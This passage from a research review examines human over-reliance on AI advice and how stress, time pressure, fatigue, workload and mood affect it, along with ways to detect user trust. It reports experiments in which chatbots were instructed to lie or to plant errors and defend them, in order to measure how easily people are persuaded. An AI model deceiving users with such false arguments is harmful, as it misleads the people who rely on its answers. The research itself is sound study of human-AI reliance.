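The reported accuracy of 70.0% also appears to include predictions for the people on whom Chung and Yang built the tree. They describe building it on 80% of the participants and testing it on the other 20%, which is 26 people. No number of correct predictions out of 26 gives 70.0% (18 would be 69.2% and 19 would be 73.1%), but 91 out of 130 does. They also report that the tree identified 88% of disbelievers and 100% of oscillators, which matches 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators in the full sample. A tree can closely fit the people it was built on without being able to predict anyone new. Chung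 and Yang had also used all 130 participants to choose the seven characteristics, so even a proper test on the remaining 26 would have been too favourable.

If the figures do cover everyone, the tree correctly classified only 55 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers and put the other 36 into one of the unusual types. About half of the people it classified as unusual were actually Bayesian, so a company that used it to decide who needed special handling would choose the wrong person about half the time.

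### Over-reliance as an individual characteristic

How people have used an AI's advice so far is a better guide to how they will use it later than their personality scores are. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some had a mixture of the two. A smaller group worked without AI. Nobody received feedback after the practice puzzles.

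In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, with or without on-screen timers. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior. Among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, the timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% and cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds. Among those who answered before seeing it, over-reliance was 36% without timers and 44% with them.

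Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more and a less over-reliant half, separately for the first and the last ten minutes. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. Based on the published test statistics, roughly 70% of people stayed in the same half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The pattern is real, but about three in ten people switched halves within twenty minutes.

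The first experiment, with 159 people, had a similar result overall, with one exception. Participants worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. For those who began without timers, behaviour in the first block did not predict behaviour in the other three. That analysis included only 41 people, so it could have missed a moderate association, but a person's rate of over-reliance may also be stable only when conditions stay the same.

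Swaroop and colleagues think an underlying trait may explain this stability, but stability over twenty minutes is weak evidence for a trait. People who saw the recommendation with the puzzle gave no first answer, so some of their apparent over-reliance may have been their own mistakes, and the stable characteristic could be skill or effort. Participants also never found out when the AI had misled them, so they had little reason to change how much they relied on it.

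Neither the Big Five traits nor need for cognition, all measured by questionnaire, significantly predicted who was over-reliant. People's ratings of their own performance under time pressure came closest to significance (p = 0.051, among those with timers). More neurotic people tended to be less over-reliant, which is consistent with Chung and Yang's finding that disbelievers were more neurotic, but the relation was not significant (p = 0.07 without timers and 0.16 with them). Swaroop and colleagues measured most of the traits with only two questions each, so they could have missed a weak relation.

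The division into halves still had some practical meaning, since only the less over-reliant half was more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it. This is partly true by definition, because copying bad recommendations lowers accuracy, but much the same pattern appeared when Swaroop and colleagues classified people by their first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the last ten. In an exploratory analysis of people under time pressure, the more over-reliant half solved hard puzzles better when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation (70% against 55%). The less over-reliant half did about equally well either way.

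### Learning with and without feedback

The Beta model assumes that a person finds out after each recommendation whether it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't get this feedback. In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly on physics and probability, such as whether a bathtub full to the brim will overflow when the ice floating in it melts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

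In the third experiment, the chatbot built a record over the first four questions by arguing for the correct answer every time or never. Half of the 420 students were told the correct answer after each question. Some students saw only a one-line hint, and the others had a full conversation. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot now argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations switched to that answer.

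| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the chatbot's record made a large difference. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer. The gap between 48% and 38% is within the range of chance, so the bad record had no detectable effect on how persuasive the chatbot was.

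Feedback did not make people better at recognising a false argument. Every switch in the table is a case of over-reliance. The switch rate was highest, at 67%, among people who had correctly learned that the chatbot was reliable, and this trust misled them on the fifth question. Knowing a chatbot's record helps people estimate how often it will be wrong, but not which answers are wrong.

Learning that a chatbot had been wrong made people less likely to accept its advice, but most still did when they were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, which used the questions participants felt least sure about, the chatbot persuaded 95% of people after four correct answers and 61% after four wrong ones, all with feedback. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, it persuaded 90% after correct answers and 89% after wrong ones.

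People without feedback could partly detect the chatbot's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet resisting its false claims did not make them warier of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable, so in the Beta model's terms they did not count the disagreement as a failure. People's stated opinions reflected the chatbot's accuracy slightly more than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, participants said that the chatbot with the perfect record had been wrong less often (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0), although it was no more persuasive.

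The fourth experiment compared a newer chatbot with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. The chatbot's answer prevailed in 83% of first disagreements, before it had any record. This rose to 90% after four correct answers and fell to 55% after two correct and two wrong. When trust starts this high, it has little room to rise, so people mostly learn from experience when to lower it. For human advisers, the record made no reliable difference (51% and 45%).

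All of these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because the chatbot was trying to persuade and participants earned nothing for correct answers. The effect of feedback is more likely to generalise, because people outside the laboratory seldom get a prompt correction. A dermatologist who removes a lesion on an AI's advice soon learns from the biopsy whether it was malignant, but one who leaves a lesion alone on the AI's advice may hear nothing for months. The dermatologist's trust would then reflect the AI's false alarms much more than the cancers it missed.

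### Which people were easier to persuade

In the first three experiments, participants completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion after the conversations. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to switch to the chatbot's answer. Of the questionnaire's ten parts, need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, was most clearly related to switching. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to switch. After correction for the ten tests, this result just missed significance (p = 0.054), though the corresponding result for changes in confidence was significant. With feedback, the difference between a good and a bad record was much larger, at 46 points.

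These results concern who gave in to the chatbot, with or without feedback. They don't show that people with a high need for cognition learned more from its record. That would require their responses to a good and a bad record to differ more than other people's.

Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this result mostly compares students who knew little with students who knew somewhat more. In Küper and colleagues' study, by contrast, more experienced dermatologists were harder to persuade.

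## Stress, time pressure, workload, fatigue and mood

Most comparisons so far have been between people. One person can also treat the same advice differently at different times, for example at the end of a night shift and after a good night's sleep.

A state can change how readily a person accepts advice of any kind, or how well they tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates these effects in a formula for accuracy after advice. Take a question with two possible answers. Let $p_H$ be the person's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, let $h$ be the share of right advice that the person accepts and $f$ the share of wrong advice. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently:

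$$\text{accuracy} = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-f) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,h$$

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly keeps their answer, and where the person rightly switches. If a state raises both $h$ and $f$ by the same amount $x$, accuracy changes by $x\,(p_{AI}-p_H)$. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a rested doctor 75%. If the doctor accepted 10 percentage points more of the AI's advice, right and wrong alike, the doctor's accuracy would rise by half a point. If exhaustion lowered the doctor's own accuracy to 60%, the same change would add two points. Accepting more advice when tired or stressed can therefore be reasonable. A state is harmful when it makes people accept more wrong advice but not more right advice.

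### Stress

Researchers usually induce stress in the laboratory with the Trier Social Stress Test, which combines a mock job interview with mental arithmetic. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, gave it to 42 people, most of them students. Participants had five minutes to prepare a speech about why they should get their dream job and five minutes to deliver it. They then spent five minutes counting down from 2047 in steps of 17. Two people posing as experts watched them. On another day, the same participants talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15, with no experts present.

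Doroc and colleagues checked that the procedure worked by measuring the hormone cortisol in saliva, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweating) and participants' ratings of their mood. Sweating and heart rate rise within seconds and return to normal within minutes. Cortisol takes some minutes to rise and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes, so an experimenter has about an hour to test decisions.

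The task involved no AI. Participants judged whether any selection from eight items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Higher cortisol led to worse decisions, and the largest losses came when participants were both stressed and short of time, although this last result comes from an unplanned analysis. Stress should therefore make good advice more valuable, but may also make bad advice harder to detect.

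In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used the Trier test to study how stress affects reliance on AI advice. Participants tried to learn a pattern over many rounds, with advice from a reliable AI partner and an unreliable one that alternated every ten rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to stress or no stress, and offered some of them money as motivation. Both stress and money affected how people relied on the reliable partner, and money had the stronger effect. Neither had much effect, if any, on how they relied on the unreliable partner.

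People also took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and took longest when both stressed and motivated by money. This suggests that stress does not simply make people act without thinking. But the extra time does not show that stressed people judged the advice better, because they may have been hesitating rather than checking it carefully.

Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, used a gentler method and added brain imaging. They split 36 people into three equal groups, which read about COVID-19 emergencies of different severity and imagined themselves in them for three minutes. Negative mood rose in the medium and severe groups, but skin conductance rose reliably only in the severe group. Participants then made 15 choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and could change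 each choice after seeing an AI's recommendation.

The group with the severe scenario trusted the AI less than the group with the mildest one (3.7 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale), but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to its recommendation. When participants chose supplies for a group of people, those under high stress switched more often (55% against 30%). That difference could easily be due to chance, since each group had twelve people and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 54 percentage points.

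Interviews suggest why people's reliance on the AI might not match their trust in it. Six of the twelve people in the high-stress group said they relied on the AI when choosing for others because they were unsure what most people would need. They may have trusted the AI less than calmer people did, but trusted their own judgement even less. The choices had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether stress led people to accept bad advice.

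Yang, Zhu and Rau used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen at 19 points over the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reasoning and self-control. When people decided alone, activity rose significantly at nine points in the high-stress group and three in the low-stress group. With the AI's help, it rose significantly at four points in the high-stress group and seven in the low-stress group. The researchers suggest that the reduced activity reflects stressed people's lower trust, but it would fit equally well with people handing some of the thinking to the AI. Counting significant points in each group also does not directly test whether the groups differed.

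Two studies that did not involve AI found no effect of stress on people's decisions. In *Social learning under acute stress*, Cingl (2018) put 140 people through a stressful or a neutral procedure and then measured how much weight they gave to information from other people's decisions. Cortisol, heart rate and mood showed that the stressed group was under considerable strain, but its members used the information no differently from the neutral group. Taking account of the Big Five traits did not change this result. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* also reports no effect on several kinds of choice, including trust in other people and risk-taking.

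One explanation for such mixed findings is that the effects of stress depend on how people see their situation. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on emergency medical staff, which suggests that stress can sharpen attention when people believe they can cope and impair memory when they do not. In one simulated cardiac emergency, paramedics under high stress still completed their well-rehearsed checklists, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case afterwards. If stress affects responses to AI advice in the same way, it might interfere less with a practised response to a familiar alert than with judging an unexpected recommendation.

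### Time pressure

Time pressure is easier to create in an experiment than stress. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each reasoning puzzle and let another 257 take as long as they liked. Everyone could consult a chatbot that gave a right or a wrong answer, except on one randomly placed puzzle that they had to solve alone. 33% of the people with the time limit solved that puzzle correctly, compared with 47% of the others, so the limit made the task harder.

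People with a time limit neither consulted the chatbot more nor accepted its answers more often than people without one. They consulted it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54%. When they did consult it, they followed its right answers less often (67% against 80%) and its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). The time limit therefore seems to have led people to follow less good advice without protecting them from bad advice. However, the difference between these two changes was not statistically reliable (p = 0.102), so the time limit may have lowered both rates about equally.

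The design of the puzzles could explain this pattern, if it is real. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, so people who ran short of time, skimmed its reply and relied on intuition would give the same wrong answers without being persuaded by it, and would miss its right answers. Time pressure would then reduce the chatbot's actual influence both when it was right and when it was wrong, but only the drop in right answers would be visible.

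Even so, access to the chatbot raised average accuracy, although half of its answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 33% to 39% under the time limit and from 47% to 52% without one, a similar gain in both groups. Shaw and Nave emphasise that a correct chatbot can make up for the effects of hurry. This is true, but people in a hurry would need to know that the chatbot is correct.

Timers had a clearer effect in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, where they markedly raised over-reliance among people who saw the recommendation with the question. The difference may be due to how long it took to get advice. Swaroop and colleagues' participants could save time by accepting the recommendation already on the screen, while Shaw and Nave's had to use part of their 30 seconds to type a question and read the reply.

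The effect of time pressure also depends on when in the decision it occurs. According to the research that Hou and colleagues review, people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have had little time to look at a case beforehand. When they have enough time after seeing the suggestion, they evaluate it better and are less likely to follow it blindly. A doctor with two minutes for a scan might therefore do better to spend the first minute without the AI. However, in a student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), time limits had no significant effect on how often people took advice from either ChatGPT or a person in a game about trust.

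### How haste and advice combine

The drift diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions, shows how a deadline could change the influence of advice. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence as a running total that starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. The person decides when the total reaches either boundary.

The drift is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. It is high when the question is easy or the person is skilled. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, since a person collects more evidence before deciding when the boundaries are further apart. The starting point represents a leaning towards one answer before any evidence arrives, and advice can move this point.

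Let $v$ be the drift, $a$ the distance between the boundaries, and $z$ the relative starting point, from 0 at the boundary for the wrong answer to 1 at the boundary for the right one. With noise of one unit, the probability of a right answer is:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1-e^{-2vaz}}{1-e^{-2va}}$$

Suppose the drift is 0.5 and the boundaries are 2 apart. Without advice, a person starts halfway between them (0.5) and is right 73% of the time. If wrong advice moves the start to 0.3, accuracy falls to 52%. A person in a hurry decides on less evidence, which the model represents with closer boundaries. The last column of the table halves the distance between them.

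| | Unhurried ($a=2$) | Hurried ($a=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice ($z=0.7$) | 87% correct | 80% correct |
| No advice ($z=0.5$) | 73% correct | 62% correct |
| Wrong advice ($z=0.3$) | 52% correct | 41% correct |

Halving the boundary shortens the average decision without advice by almost three quarters and lowers accuracy by 11 points. The person also ends up agreeing less often with right advice (80%, down from 87%) and more often with wrong advice (59%, up from 48%). Shaw and Nave found a similar fall for right advice but no rise for wrong advice.

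The calculation assumes that advice moves the starting point by the same fraction of the distance, whether people are hurried or not. Advice might instead count as a fixed amount of evidence. In the unhurried case, it moved the start by 0.4 units (a fifth of 2). If it moved the start just as far when the boundaries were only 1 apart, the start would lie at 0.1 after wrong advice, and accuracy would fall to 15%. Right advice would raise accuracy to 94%. People in a hurry would then depend heavily on the AI, because its advice would supply most of the little evidence they need.

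The best direct evidence on this question comes from *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis in which 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a person. Advice mainly shifted the starting point of people's judgements, and the bias towards agreeing was stronger under time pressure and when the advice was better. But the effect depended on the source. With enough time, people leaned towards disagreeing with an AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure weakened this resistance but did not make people rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time.

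Published studies suggest that advice can also affect decisions through the other parts of the model. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. In the first experiment, 46 people agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice, with no clear difference between AI and human advice. But they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice. In the model, this delay came from a larger distance to the boundary, meaning more caution, rather than from a different starting point. The result was the same when people were told that the human advice came from expert radiologists.

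If people are more cautious with AI advice, a deadline might reduce that caution. This would fit van Rossum's finding that time pressure weakened resistance to a poor AI. But it is a guess, because van Maanen and colleagues did not compare people with and without a deadline.

An aid's reliability may determine which part of the decision process it affects. *Automated decision aids* compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but they counted the more reliable aid's recommendation directly as evidence for an answer. Those who trusted the aid more did this more. In *A race to belief* (2025), 102 people chose whether to ask an AI or a human, and again the starting point was almost neutral. As they considered each question, they came to prefer the AI for factual questions and humans for social ones. A shift in the starting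 point is therefore one plausible effect of advice, but not the only one.

### Money at stake

Performance pressure comes from the consequences of doing well or badly. It might make people check advice more carefully, or worry them so much that they perform worse, which athletes call choking. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested the effects of a threatened loss and a deadline. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews.

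Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The basic scheme paid $0.50 for a correct answer. Another scheme also took away $0.80 for each wrong answer. The last paid the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and some saw a written explanation from ChatGPT.

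The effects of pressure depended on what people saw. The table shows changes in relative AI reliance (fixing mistakes after correct advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping correct answers after wrong advice).

| | Threatened loss | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | AI reliance about the same, self-reliance lower | AI reliance about the same, self-reliance lower |
| Highlighted words | AI reliance higher, self-reliance unchanged | Both lower |
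| Written explanation | Both lower | Both lower |

Haduong and Smith write that hurried participants relied more on the AI, which lowered both measures. But accepting more advice would, on its own, raise one of them, relative AI reliance. When both fall, people are missing more of the right advice and accepting more of the wrong advice, so they have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Making hurried people more sceptical of all advice would therefore not solve the problem.

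The changes were small, however. With written explanations, the threat of a loss lowered relative AI reliance by about 5% and relative self-reliance by about 8%. In the regression analysis, the payment scheme did not significantly predict relative AI reliance, but it did predict overall accuracy, which was slightly lower under the time limit. Each person received wrong advice on only four reviews per scheme and was often wrong before seeing the advice, so individual scores are very imprecise.

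Pressure affected people's speed more clearly than their accuracy. Under a threatened loss, they took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, with little effect on accuracy. Under the time limit, they took an average of 20 seconds, compared with 30 in the basic scheme, so many did not use all the time they had. People judge these reviews only slightly better than chance, so extra care may have been of little use because they did not know what to look for.

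Motivation made a much larger difference in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which used puzzles that people can solve if they try. About half of the 450 participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table compares how often people in both experiments followed the chatbot after consulting it.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference |
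|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

With rewards and feedback, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often (42% against 20%) and accepted slightly more of its right ones, so they had not just become more suspicious of it. They also did much better on the puzzle they had to solve alone (64% against 42%), so they were probably working harder. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

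In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a financial reward for correct answers was also enough to make participants ask for the AI's advice much less often. A further experiment with 853 people removed the choice of whether to receive advice. Stakes then raised accuracy only among those who had advice, which suggests that people used it more carefully when mistakes had consequences.

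### Fatigue and sleep loss

Sleep-deprived people have less energy to verify a recommendation, but they may know that they are impaired and take more care. Early evidence of such care comes from a 2011 German experiment in which 32 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it. The students could accept the diagnosis at once or first look at tank levels, valve flows and other readings.

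Each student worked one daytime session and one from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. To check the effect of the lost sleep, the researchers measured sleepiness and reaction time. Average sleepiness was 4.7 on a seven-point rating scale at night and 2.4 by day, and reactions were slower at night (309 against 293 milliseconds).

The students correctly identified more than 98% of faults with the aid, both day and night. At night they checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully and were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But this extra care left them worse at side tasks, such as recording carbon dioxide levels every minute, and more likely to struggle when they had to work without the aid again.

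The evidence about wrong advice is limited because the aid gave only one wrong diagnosis in the experiment. Half of the students received it during the day and half at night, so the comparison is based on 16 decisions in each condition. The researchers had also warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. People at work may not get such a reminder before each shift.

Psychologists explain the extra care by supposing that people under strain protect their main goal and neglect lesser ones. Tired people would then keep checking an AI as long as they consider checking part of their main job, but a radiologist mainly concerned with finishing a long list of scans might neglect it. This would reconcile the experiment with a 2019 review, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. The review warns that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when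 they are at the end of a shift, have several tasks at once and are using a system that has usually been reliable. Because it describes these conditions together, it does not show that fatigue alone reduces checking.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty military personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. An automated system marked possible targets, but it missed some dangerous objects and marked some harmless ones. Participants searched once without the markings, while still alert, and three times with them as the hours passed.

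With the markings, detection accuracy stayed the same as people grew more tired, but their trust in the system fell and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Less reliable confidence ratings could be dangerous even if accuracy holds up, because naval staff use such ratings to decide which equipment to send to investigate. A tired operator may also be less able to judge when to ask for help.

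The experiment cannot show that the system protected people from the effects of fatigue, because nobody searched without the markings while tired. Participants also saw more of the system's errors with each session, which could lower trust even without fatigue.

Growing reliance on AI over a long session is similarly hard to attribute to fatigue. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) reviews research in which over-reliance rose as people repeatedly used an AI that recommended complete answers. Over-reliance also rose when people had only short sessions spread over a longer period, so tiredness may not be the cause. People may have gradually stopped engaging with the task because the AI always offered a finished answer.

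Sleep loss may do more harm when a system's behaviour changes. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes an experiment at Washington State University in which sleep-deprived people had difficulty adapting their decisions to new circumstances. A sleep-deprived person who has learned that an AI is reliable might be slow to notice when it no longer is. The students in the German experiment did not show this weakness when their aid failed, but the warning they had received may have prepared them for the failure.

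### Workload

Workload is the amount a person must attend to at once. Researchers can raise it by adding a second task or making the main one harder, then confirm the increase by asking people how much effort they needed. When people have a second task, checking the AI's recommendation takes attention away from it, so even a person who wants the right answer may decide that checking isn't worthwhile.

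Most of the available evidence concerns harder tasks. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorting shapes asked an automated aid for help more often when the shapes were hard to sort, and the aid influenced them more. Correct cues then made them more efficient, but an unreliable aid could hinder them. Zhang and Reicherts report a similar result from two of their own studies. People often used AI recommendations appropriately for easy decisions but over-relied on them much more for difficult decisions, which they could not judge for themselves.

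A person facing a hard question lacks the knowledge to check the answer, but a busy expert may lack only the time, so these findings do not show that busy experts will accept more wrong advice. Airline pilots whom Zhang and Reicherts interviewed worried about lacking time. They said they would not trust an AI blindly, but did not want to review every recommendation. They feared that a system that misjudged a complex situation would add to their work when they were least able to take on more.

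### Mood

Mood is the least studied of these states, and experiments on stress seldom isolate it. Yang, Zhu and Rau's participants felt worse after imagining a severe emergency, so the fall in their trust may have come from low mood, fear or the body's stress response. An experiment on mood alone would need to make people sad or cheerful without threatening or exciting them.

Unpleasant states do not all have the same effect. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, people gave more weight to an AI's advice after a task that evoked anxiety about close relationships. In the experiment with the imagined emergency, people trusted an AI less. The first experiment measured changes in people's estimates, while the clearest result of the second came from a questionnaire. Even so, "negative mood" is probably too broad a category to predict whether someone will accept advice.

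### Do states change which traits matter?

A deadline might affect some people more than others. A person who enjoys thinking may lose that advantage when there is no time to think, and someone who trusts AI may depend on it even more. Shaw and Nave tested whether a time limit changed how trust in AI, need for cognition and fluid intelligence were related to consulting the chatbot and following it. They found no significant change for any of the three traits (p = 0.70, 0.58 and 0.46, respectively, for following the chatbot).

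The experiment was large enough to rule out very strong interactions but not moderate ones. The time limit multiplied the odds ratio for trust by about 0.93 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.66 to 1.33), so the ratio could be about a third lower or higher under time pressure. The analysis also combined right and wrong advice, so opposite effects of a deadline on the two could have cancelled out.

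Haduong and Smith expected attitudes to risk to predict how people used advice under pressure, with cautious people taking more care. They measured risk attitude with a questionnaire, which classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, and with a series of choices between lotteries, which classed 70% as risk-averse. Neither score predicted accuracy or the use of right or wrong advice. General trust in AI did not predict how people used the advice either. Trust in the particular AI did, but participants rated that AI only after they had used it.

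## Detecting a user's trust, stress or fatigue

Trust, stress and fatigue can all change within a single session, so questionnaire answers from the start of the day soon go out of date. A system that takes these states into account has to keep estimating them while the person works. Researchers have tried this with signals ranging from simple ratings to electrical activity at the scalp.

To build most of these detectors, researchers record a signal, such as where a person looks, and label each recording, for example as "high trust", usually based on the person's own rating. They train a model to predict the labels from the signals, then test it on recordings they had set aside. The model's score depends on the labels and the test as much as on the sensor.

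### What each signal could mean

No signal in the table responds only to trust, stress or fatigue.

| Signal | What the system records | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Ratings of trust, stress or sleepiness | The person's current state | Politeness, a habit of giving high ratings |
| Interaction logs | Accepted advice, clicks, copying, pauses | Trust or over-reliance | Prior agreement with the advice, hurry, a hard task |
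| Language | The wording of messages | Trust, doubt or frustration | Writing style, manners, language skills |
| Eye movements | Where and how long a person looks, pupil width | Attention, checking, mental effort | Page layout, familiarity with the subject, lighting |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating | Stress or excitement | Heat, movement |
| Heart rate | The pulse and how much the time between beats varies | Stress or mental effort | Exercise, caffeine, breathing |
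| Facial video | Expressions and small muscle movements | Emotion, doubt or drowsiness | Concentration, talking, a reaction to the content |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Uncertainty, effort or sleepiness | Blinks, muscle tension, unrelated thoughts |

### Asking the user

The simplest method is to ask users. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after every decision. The ratings helped predict the next decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason also checked whether giving ratings changed how people relied on the AI, and found no sign that it did.

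Frequent questions interrupt people's work, however, and a radiologist with 100 scans to read won't want to answer a question about each one. Ratings also have biases. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) mention two in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*: people want to give socially acceptable answers, and the first rating in a series tends to be higher than later ones.

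These problems are the main reason to look for other signals. But many detectors learn from people's own ratings, so when judged against those ratings, they can at best match the results of asking people directly.

### Estimating trust from past decisions

A system already has a record of which recommendations a person accepted. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test system for trust calibration, combines this record with questionnaire answers. If a person has accepted $k$ recommendations and rejected $m$, and $b$ is the starting estimate, the standard form of this calculation is:

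$$\text{estimated trust} = \frac{k + 2b}{k + m + 2}$$

With a starting estimate of 0.5, eight acceptances and two rejections give 9/12, or 0.75.

Oddly, the questionnaire part scores worries about privacy and risk in the same direction as favourable answers, so a more worried person starts with a higher trust estimate.

The counts measure reliance, which can have causes other than trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists reasons people rely on AI, including saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do.

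Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust mainly from how well the AI had performed. One of their estimators gives more weight to recent results. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the AI's answer to question $t$ was right and 0 if it was wrong. Estimated trust $\tau$ starts at 0, stays between −1 and 1, and changes after each question:

$$\tau_t = r\,(2a_t - 1) + (1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

The smoothing parameter $r$ sets how much the latest result counts. If $r$ is 0.2, two right answers raise the estimate to 0.20 and then 0.36, and a wrong answer after that lowers it to 0.09.

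Srinivasan and Thomason built five estimators using 45 sessions of 30 decisions each, then tested them on 30 other sessions. They counted trust below 5 out of 10 as low and above 8 as high. The table shows how well each estimator matched people's ratings in the test sessions. F1 combines the share of an estimator's flags that are right with the share of low-trust or high-trust moments that it finds. If both shares are 50%, F1 is 0.5.

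| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the person's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed results (the formula above) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Smoothed results, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

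The regression model's estimates had the highest correlation with people's ratings, but that correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about 26% of the variation in the ratings. The model was also one of the weaker estimators at detecting high trust, the state in which people are most likely to accept wrong advice.

The estimators' scores are modest partly because they use so little information about the person. The smoothing formula gives the same estimate for everyone who saw the same sequence of right and wrong answers, although people differ widely in how they react to an error. Guo and Yang's model had separate weights for each person and was much more precise, but it needed regular trust ratings.

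These estimators also require prompt feedback on whether the advice was right, which many jobs do not provide.

### Action patterns that mark over-reliance on chatbots

More detailed logs may show how people work with advice, as well as whether they accept it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recruited 77 people at two universities. Participants ranked items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. A chatbot built on GPT-4 helped them. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make particular errors and defend them if challenged.

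A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. For the summary and trip tasks, a person's over-reliance score was the share of the planted errors left in their final answer. For the ranking task, it was how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it.

Liu and colleagues divided the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. Five patterns were related to over-reliance:

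- In trip planning, over-reliant people copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs without editing. Less over-reliant people did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- Less over-reliant people read the task carefully at the start, before turning to the chatbot.
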